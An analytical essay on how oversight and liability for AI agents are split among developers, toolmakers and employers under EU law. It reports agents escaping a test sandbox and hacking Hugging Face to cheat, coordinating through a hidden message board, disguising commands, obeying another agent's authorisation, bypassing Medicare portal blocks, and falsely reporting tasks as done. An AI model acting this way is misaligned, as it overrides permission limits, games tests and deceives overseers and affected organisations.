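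The combinations would be the most informative. A better screen might help only recruiters who have three minutes to read it. In that case, neither B nor D could achieve much alone, and the law would have to require something of both. If recruiters missed most of the errors even under the best conditions, the sceptics would be right about this kind of tool, and better instructions or more training would probably not solve the problem.

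However, an afternoon in a laboratory cannot reproduce the effects of months of routine. If eight of the 40 applications contain errors, recruiters will soon learn to look for them. Sterz and colleagues say that people stop paying attention when a system is nearly always right, so rare errors are the harder test. A second stage should therefore run for at least six months at real employers, with planted errors in perhaps one application in 200. B could assign the better screen to half of its customers at random, and the employers could vary their recruiters' workload. Testing whether recruiters notice bias against a whole group would need a separate task.

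## Who oversees AI agents

Suppose the employer D replaces its screening tool with a recruitment agent. The agent ranks applicants as the old tool did, but it also asks them for missing documents, books interviews and sends rejections. B built the agent on A's model. Its email and calendar tools come from two other companies, D's IT department decides which accounts it can use, and the recruiter E gives it instructions every morning.

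If the agent takes 25 steps for each of 400 applicants, E would have 10,000 steps to review. At ten seconds each, that would take almost 28 hours, and D would have little reason to use an agent. E could also miss a harmful pattern, because each step can look harmless on its own. For example, the agent might give 8 a.m. interviews mostly to applicants with young children.

This causes problems for every way of assigning oversight. Dividing it by role works only if E has something to check while checking can still help. Developers could take on more of the duty, but A and B do not know which accounts D will connect or what E will ask for. Giving every actor a duty would include the calendar company, which sees only bookings and cannot tell whether an applicant should have had one.

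Gardhouse and colleagues think the makers of such tools are perhaps the hardest part of the problem. An agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on its tools, yet the AI Act requires little of toolmakers beyond a written agreement with the system provider. The problem grows when agents deal with one another. If an applicant's agent negotiates the interview time with D's agent, no single firm can see both sides.

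### What Article 14(4) takes for granted

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) assume that a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse what it does. They argue that these assumptions often fail for agents.

Agents can work faster than anyone can read, and several may work at once. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently otherwise. E might therefore learn little from watching a trial run.

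Somebody has to think of the trigger for an automatic shutdown beforehand. D might make the agent stop before it sends more than 50 rejections in an hour, but fail to foresee that it could cancel interviews E had already booked. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. D can restore a deleted calendar entry, but an applicant who has read a mistaken rejection may already have accepted another job.

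The Act is somewhat more flexible than this criticism suggests, because a system has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". B could also make some actions reversible. If the agent held every rejection for a day before sending it, E would have at most 400 messages to review instead of 10,000 steps. But rejected applicants would hear a day later, and E would still not see most of what the agent did.

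Many agents fall outside the article because they are not high-risk. An agent that only manages a researcher's email is probably one of them.

### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are with students, whom she is supposed to supervise. She could not have noticed this problem by reviewing any single refusal.

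They propose that she do most of her oversight before and after the agent acts. She first specifies the rules, then lets the agent run, inspects the record for patterns, and revises the rules for the next run. D's rules for its recruitment agent could contain the four elements they suggest:

- Purposes: fill the vacancy, and put fair treatment before speed.
- Limits: book interviews freely, but never send a rejection that E has not seen.
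- Considerations: a gap in employment is not in itself a reason for a lower rank.
- Escalation conditions: hand the case to E if an applicant mentions a disability or the documents contradict each other.

A human assistant would not need to be told much of this, because they pick up an organisation's values from colleagues and can ask when something is unclear. Baum and colleagues think an agent cannot reliably learn values that way, so someone has to write them down. Inspection matters because nobody will think of everything the first time. For example, the head of the research group may realise how much she values supervision only when she sees the pattern of refusals.

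The escalation conditions determine how many cases E has to handle. If 2 percent of the 10,000 steps meet a condition, E has 200 cases, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. In a four-hour afternoon, E can handle 80, or 0.8 percent of the steps. D can narrow the conditions until the cases fit into the afternoon, but the agent will then decide more of the doubtful cases itself.

Baum and colleagues say the technology must be able to represent rules together with their reasons and exceptions, keep a record that a person can compare with the rules, and put revisions into effect quickly and reliably. They doubt that current agents meet these requirements, citing a study of agents in live use that found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and an inspector who relied on such reports would miss the failure. Baum and colleagues conclude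 that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight but cannot support it.

Their account is philosophical, and they leave open how well people can write such rules or how many records a person can inspect before losing concentration. They also acknowledge that documents and inspection schedules could end up satisfying a regulator without changing what the agent does.

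Baum and colleagues argue that the proposal can satisfy the AI Act. D's rule-writing could fall under Article 26, and Article 14 would require B to build an agent that can adopt the rules. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, and a regulator might object that D wrote its rules beforehand. Baum and colleagues would answer that every assignment has its own phases of specification, action and inspection, all within the period of use. This answer is convincing for the instructions E writes each morning, but less so for a policy D wrote a year ago and never revised.

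They also leave open whether writing the rules could count as a substantial modification, which would make D the provider. That would be odd, because an employer could take on B's duties by giving its agent careful instructions.

### Who answers for which failure

Baum and colleagues use their cycle to sort failures by where they arise. They call the person who delegates the task the principal and assume by default that this is the deployer.

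| What goes wrong | Recruitment example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the rules are incomplete or unsuitable | D never tells the agent to leave rejections to E | Deployer |
| Translation: the system cannot turn the rules into a form the agent can use | The system reduces "a gap is not in itself a reason for a lower rank" to a fixed points score | Provider |
| Compliance: the agent does not follow the rules | The agent sends a rejection E has not seen | Provider |
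| Inspection, through carelessness | Nobody at D reads the record | Deployer |
| Inspection, through poor design | The record is too long or incomplete for anyone to use | Provider |
| Nothing: everyone took proper care and harm happened anyway | An applicant loses an interview in a way nobody could have foreseen | Deployer, who owes an explanation but deserves no blame |

One harm can involve several of these failures, so both firms may have to answer for it.

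The list gives an investigator a sensible order of questions: whether the rule existed, whether the agent received it in a usable form, whether the agent followed it, and whether anyone checked. D can answer the first and last from its own files, but may need records from B or A for the other two.

D's agent depends on two providers, but the list does not distinguish between them. If the agent sends a rejection against the rules, A's model may have failed to follow the rule, or B's software may have left it out of the instructions it passed to the model. The list also omits the calendar company. If that company changes its tool so that a provisional booking sends an invitation, an applicant may get an invitation by mistake even though the agent followed every rule.

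Baum and colleagues leave out organisations, cases in which several people share the oversight, and cases in which several agents negotiate with each other. D is an organisation, and its IT department, its HR manager and E each set some of the rules. The failure types are still a useful guide for D, but D cannot use them to determine which of these people, or which of the two providers, is accountable.

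### The deployer's authority over actions

Wang starts with individual actions rather than the rules for a whole run. Wang accepts that model providers should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because they see dangerous capabilities first, and that they may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic uses. But Wang argues that the deployer should have the final say on whether a particular high-impact action goes ahead.

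Suppose the recruitment agent is about to send an applicant's documents to an outside firm for a background check. A could block obviously dangerous transfers, but it cannot know whether D has approved that firm, what D's contract with the firm allows, or who at D may make an exception. D knows these things and will face the consequences if the transfer is wrong.

Wang's control scheme, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, would put such an action through five checkpoints: a test of whether it is allowed, a formal opening, a note of the assumptions behind it, an approval and a record of the outcome. The record would keep the same form if D changed vendors.

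D's authority would still depend on B. Wang points out that some software holds an action until someone approves it, while in other cases the review is only advisory. If the agent sends the documents while E is still reading the request, D does not have the final say in practice.

Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang uses this finding to argue for giving deployers more authority. The finding supports making providers hand over more control at least as strongly, since those officers already have the responsibility but lack the means to meet it. Wang's comparison of provider and deployer authority is based on Wang's own ratings, not on measurements.

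The two proposals work better together. Escalation conditions like those Baum and colleagues describe would determine which actions reach a person, and Wang's checkpoints would make the agent wait for an answer. If E had to approve every transfer and booking, E would soon start approving them without checking.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found a way to use a shared service as a message board, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation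 organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

OpenAI had developed the models, was running them and controlled the test environment. It was therefore responsible for overseeing them and had most of the means to do so. It also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

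On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. Response leaders did not know how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and California has since sued OpenAI.

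OpenAI blames the failure on weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs. A split between developer and user does not explain the failure, because OpenAI was both. No contract or trade secret kept the team that saw the message board in May from telling the people who handled the July incident.

Several of the failure types occurred here, and OpenAI is responsible for all of them. The specification was poor because no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Compliance failed because some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but continued it. Inspection failed because the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests.

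The message board is harder to fit into Baum and colleagues' account, which leaves out interactions between agents. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another then posted a go-ahead on the board, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. An escalation condition is useless if an agent accepts an answer from another agent instead of from the person in charge.

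Even afterwards, METR's investigators could not read the whole record, which included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, an agent had disguised some of its commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

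OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. D could likewise have its agent pause whenever E does not answer.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

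### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's report

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page says the agent was researching public spending on medicine and reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Both say there is no evidence it reached patient records.

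The delay in disclosing the breach drew as much criticism as the breach itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on OpenAI's account and press reports, says OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. The agency read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

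OpenAI again appears to have been both developer and user. Only OpenAI could see what the agent had been doing and stop it. Services Australia was responsible for its website's security and could have fixed the flaw, but it apparently did not know about the breach until the email arrived. OpenAI had known for several weeks without telling the agency.

The AI Act's roles would not have helped, because the owner of a website that an agent visits is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. Articles 20 and 26 require reports to providers, sellers, customers and authorities. A rule for agents could also require a report to the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission, within days instead of months.

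Anthropic described similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The developer was the user here too, and it had the responsibility and the means to cut off access.

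None of the three cases tested the effects of dividing oversight between firms, so they don't show that it is harmless. Within OpenAI, a warning did not get from one team to another. A warning from D would have to pass through B, and perhaps a cloud host, to reach A.

### Evidence from ordinary commercial use

Testing also differs from commercial use in ways that could make agents look more or less dangerous than they are. OpenAI ran its hacking test without the safeguards its customers get. In experiments after the incident, it found that using the instructions and software from its ordinary products could reduce an agent's tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. But customers connect agents to their own email, files and payment accounts, and may give them vague instructions.

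One small experiment suggests that oversight that works for a developer may fail elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. A second version, with better models and another agent as its "CEO", did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

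To find out how oversight works between firms, researchers would need records on the same agents from deployers, system providers and model providers. The records would have to show:

- how many tasks the agents carried out, and in how many they broke a rule;
- who noticed first, and how long it took to reach someone who could stop the agent;
- how many cases the agents escalated, and how often people decided them correctly;
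- which firm had set the permission or instruction that led to the problem.

The number of tasks matters because one employer's experience is weak evidence of how often an agent breaks rules. If D's agent completes 3,000 tasks without breaking a rule, D can be reasonably confident only that the true rate of rule-breaking is below about one in 1,000 tasks. If 200 of B's customers each had the same result, the limit would fall to about one in 200,000, provided that somebody would have noticed a broken rule.

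Employers could check that with a harmless test. D could create a dummy account, forbid the agent to open it, and give the agent a task that would be easier to finish with the account. If the agent opened the account, D would record whether E received an alert, how quickly E stopped the agent, and how long B and A took to hear about it. Researchers could run the same test at companies that developed their own agents and at companies that bought theirs, to find out whether dividing the work between firms slows the response.

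## Whether shared duties leave anyone accountable

Critics of shared duties worry that each firm will rely on the others to give a warning, and that none of them will be held accountable if nobody does. Psychologists call the tendency to do less because others could act *diffusion of responsibility*. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called the difficulty of working out afterwards who was responsible the *problem of many hands*.

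Gardhouse and colleagues find the problem of many hands in AI agents, because several firms shape what an agent does and none of them sees the whole risk. Custers and colleagues describe four ways in which liability can fail to match responsibility:

- Nobody is liable, for example because a system decided by itself and no person was at fault.
- The wrong party is liable, often the person closest to the machine.
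- Several parties could be liable, but they blame each other and all escape.
- Several legal regimes compete, and each party relies on the one that suits it.

Giving more firms a duty makes it less likely that nobody is liable, but it also gives each firm more others to blame.

### Do people and firms do less when others share the task?

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in New York join a discussion over an intercom, during which one voice, a recording, appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the voice fell silent, compared with 62 percent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who believed there were four. The groups were small, but in *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined later studies with more than 7,700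 participants and found the same tendency, though it was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

A victim is not necessarily worse off in a crowd. If five listeners each have a 31 percent chance of helping and act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 84 percent, about the same as with a single listener. Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

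That is reassuring only when any one person can do the whole job. If a warning must pass through five firms and each forwards it 85 percent of the time, it arrives in only 44 percent of cases.

An experiment in Berlin comes closer to the work of recruiter E, who checks a tool's rankings. Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked on boards that a robot had already checked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people who worked after it found 3.3 on average, while people who worked alone found 4.2. The study was small, and it cannot show whether people found fewer defects because they left the work to a partner or because they trusted a machine that is usually right.

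Firms can also have a financial reason to wait for each other. Diekmann (1985) modelled this as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose any one of N firms can send a warning at a cost of c, and every firm gains b if at least one does. In equilibrium each firm stays silent with a probability q that makes warning and waiting equally attractive:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

If a warning costs €2,000 and is worth €10,000 to each firm, a single firm always sends it. With two firms, there is a 4 percent chance that neither sends it. With five, each firm stays silent 67 percent of the time, and there is a 13 percent chance that none of them sends it.

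A separate duty changes this calculation if an authority enforces it. Once the expected fine for silence is above €2,000, each firm does better by sending the warning, whatever the others do. If the authority catches one silent firm in ten, the fine has to be more than €20,000.

Some evidence suggests that real firms respond to liability in this way. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9 percent. This suggests that firms take less care when the cost of harm falls outside their corporate group. However, the decision shielded parent companies from their subsidiaries' liability rather than sharing a duty between them, and polluting factories may not be a good guide to AI suppliers.

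### Joint controllers

Data protection law has dealt with shared responsibility for years. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, joint controllers, which decide together why and how to use personal data, must agree on who does what. A person can exercise their rights against any of them, regardless of that agreement.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the role of joint controller broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a page on Facebook and received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. The Court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because it had helped determine which data Facebook collected for those statistics. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

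*Fashion ID* (2019) set a limit on joint responsibility. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the Court held that an advertising association could be a joint controller because it had set the rules for recording users' consent, even if it had no access to the data.

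Under Article 82, each controller responsible for the damage is liable for the full compensation, and can then recover the others' shares from them. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

In the hiring example, the employer D is a controller, and the toolmaker B looks like its processor. Processors are liable in fewer situations than controllers. But if B keeps the approved shortlists to retrain its tool, it is using the data for its own purposes and becomes a controller for that stage. An applicant might also argue that B helps determine how the scoring works and is therefore a joint controller for the scoring. That would extend the case law, and B would probably contest it. The model provider A is harder to hold liable, unless it keeps the CVs to train its model.

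### Product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes firms liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It covers software, including AI systems. The maker of the product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the product's maker built in. Firms liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses bleeding in a patient's brain because of a defect in the underlying model, and the patient's injury costs €200,000. The patient could claim the whole sum from the toolmaker. If the toolmaker went bankrupt, the patient could claim it from the model provider. The directive does not apply to the hospital if it only uses the tool, but the patient could still sue the hospital under other laws.

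A small company that supplies a software component can agree with the product's maker that the maker will not recover money from it, but the victim can still sue the small company. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If B builds such software into its tool, B is liable for defects in it.

The directive also helps victims prove their claims. It gives courts rules on disclosing evidence and lets them presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

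Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that firms put on the market after that date. If a state is late, its residents generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the national law is in place.

The main obstacle for a rejected job applicant is that the directive covers only certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, so an unfair rejection alone is not covered. An applicant who developed clinical depression might have a claim, but would have to show that a biased ranking made the tool "defective" under a law about safety.

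### What the withdrawn directive left open

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with this kind of harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. A court could have ordered a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved that the firm had breached a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output.

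The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer finds no replacement for it. Custers and colleagues had earlier cited the proposal as a sign that the EU was moving towards their idea of reversing the burden of proof.

Without it, national courts apply their own rules on fault and causation. If an applicant proves that D gave E only 36 seconds per application, the applicant may still have to prove that E would have corrected the ranking with more time. D has good grounds to dispute that, given the evidence on human overseers, so it could admit that it neglected its oversight duty and still owe the applicant nothing.

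### Who can be fined, and by whom

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, authorities can fine providers, deployers, importers and distributors that breach their duties for high-risk systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms. If D is a medium-sized firm with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million. Article 101 sets a similar maximum for model providers, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

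B could be fined for a screen that makes oversight impossible, and D for appointing an untrained recruiter. A could be fined for inadequate documentation but not for failing to support oversight, and E could not be fined at all. Fines for failed oversight of hiring tools cannot start until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

Different authorities supervise these firms. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the EU's AI Office enforces those on general-purpose models. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both. An authority investigating D's complaint about B's tool could therefore trace the fault to A's model and find that a different regulator supervises A.

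These authorities can demand documents and data sets, inspect premises and, under certain conditions, see source code. But they have to know what to investigate. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system, and this link is hard to establish when a model, a tool and a workplace all contributed. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate such incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement to report the results.

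They also doubt that the authorities have enough staff. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 in its safety unit alone. The office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while leading AI companies in Europe typically pay $241,000 to $422,000. If the office rarely catches violators, risking even a large maximum fine may cost a company less than complying.

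Accountability also depends on what regulators can check. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that they can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot easily tell whether that person can catch errors.

Victims can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue. Any fine goes to the public budget. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that supervision falls almost entirely on the authorities, though people can bring claims under other EU law.

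### A rejected applicant seeks redress

Suppose F, an experienced warehouse supervisor, applies to D after a year of parental leave. A's model marks her down, B's tool ranks her 140th, and E approves the list. F loses a job worth €30,000 to her in the first year. The table shows what she could do once all the relevant rules apply.

| Route | Whom it can reach | What F could get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
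| Equality law | D | Compensation | She needs facts that suggest discrimination |
| GDPR | D; B if it is a controller or broke a processor's duties | An explanation; compensation | She must show a breach that caused her damage |
| Product liability | B and A | Nothing for the lost job | The directive does not cover this harm |
| National fault-based claims | Possibly A, B or D | Compensation | She must usually prove fault and causation |
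| Complaint under the AI Act | B or D | An investigation, and perhaps a fine | She receives no money |

Her best claim is probably for indirect sex discrimination, because more women than men take long parental leave. Under EU equality law, if F shows facts from which a court can presume discrimination, D must prove there was none. But F knows only her own CV and that she was rejected. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what grounds. It added that a court may treat an employer's complete refusal to give information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

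The GDPR could give F more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that someone subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. If E's approval was a formality, F could ask D how the tool had scored her, learn that the gap in her employment had lowered her score, and use that in her discrimination claim. If E had genuinely reviewed her application, this right might not apply, and good oversight would leave her with less information. She could still ask for the explanation that the AI Act requires D to give.

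D is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the tool. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that a firm can't avoid liability just because a system did something unpredictable, since the firm has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens.

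Holding B liable is harder in the EU, because equality law on recruitment applies mainly to employers. American courts have begun to consider whether vendors can be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells an AI screening tool, had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

F may therefore win €30,000 from D, which could try to recover some of it from B under their contract. A might never have to explain anything to F, even though the bias was in A's model. The law does give her one firm to hold accountable, but D's payment would not ensure that anyone repairs the model.

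### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California will test whether general laws that weren't written for AI can hold a developer accountable for failed oversight. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

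California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising constant oversight and secure test environments. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes an allegation of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight".

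The dispute is partly about records. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state alleges that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

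OpenAI has so far replied through the press. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

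That last point resembles the evasion that critics of shared duties fear, where no company can be held accountable for a problem because they all have it. It may be a fair complaint about which companies the state chooses to sue, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI made misleading promises, because those promises were its own.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and award restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total at most $400,000. It could also count misleading statements to many customers separately, which would make the total much higher. The orders and the surrender of profits may matter more than the penalties.

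As of early December, the case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Even a victory for California would settle little about supply chains, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. But it would show that a state can enforce a company's public promises about oversight without an AI Act.

### What keeps sharing from becoming evasion

Every task needs a named party responsible for it, because the bystander experiments and the volunteer's dilemma both suggest that when anyone may do a task, it is easy to leave it to someone else. Requiring B to test each model update before using it avoids this problem, which a duty to "cooperate on bias" would invite. A regulator can also check whether B ran the tests without first working out what A and D did.

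Victims need a first point of contact that can't send them away. If D has that role, it should have to get an explanation from the other firms within a fixed time and pass it on. If D only had to forward F's letter, F could wait months while the firms argued over who was at fault.

The firms also have to keep records that the people judging them can get. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would tie every AI agent to an identified legal person, because current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They have not yet tested it in practice. A register would help an investigator find the right company, but California already knows whom to ask and says it still lacks the documents. A court should be able to presume a fact against a firm that withholds the relevant records. The withdrawn directive contained such a rule,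 and the Product Liability Directive has one for the harms it covers.

Joint and several liability gives victims the strongest protection when firms blame each other, because a victim can be paid before the firms settle who was at fault. It can also be unfair, since if D and B both went bankrupt, A could owe F the full €30,000 for a bias that A had disclosed and B had chosen to ignore. A reasonable compromise would make a firm liable for the whole loss only if it had breached a duty of its own that contributed to the harm. A could then avoid that liability by showing that it had tested its model, warned its customers and kept records of both.
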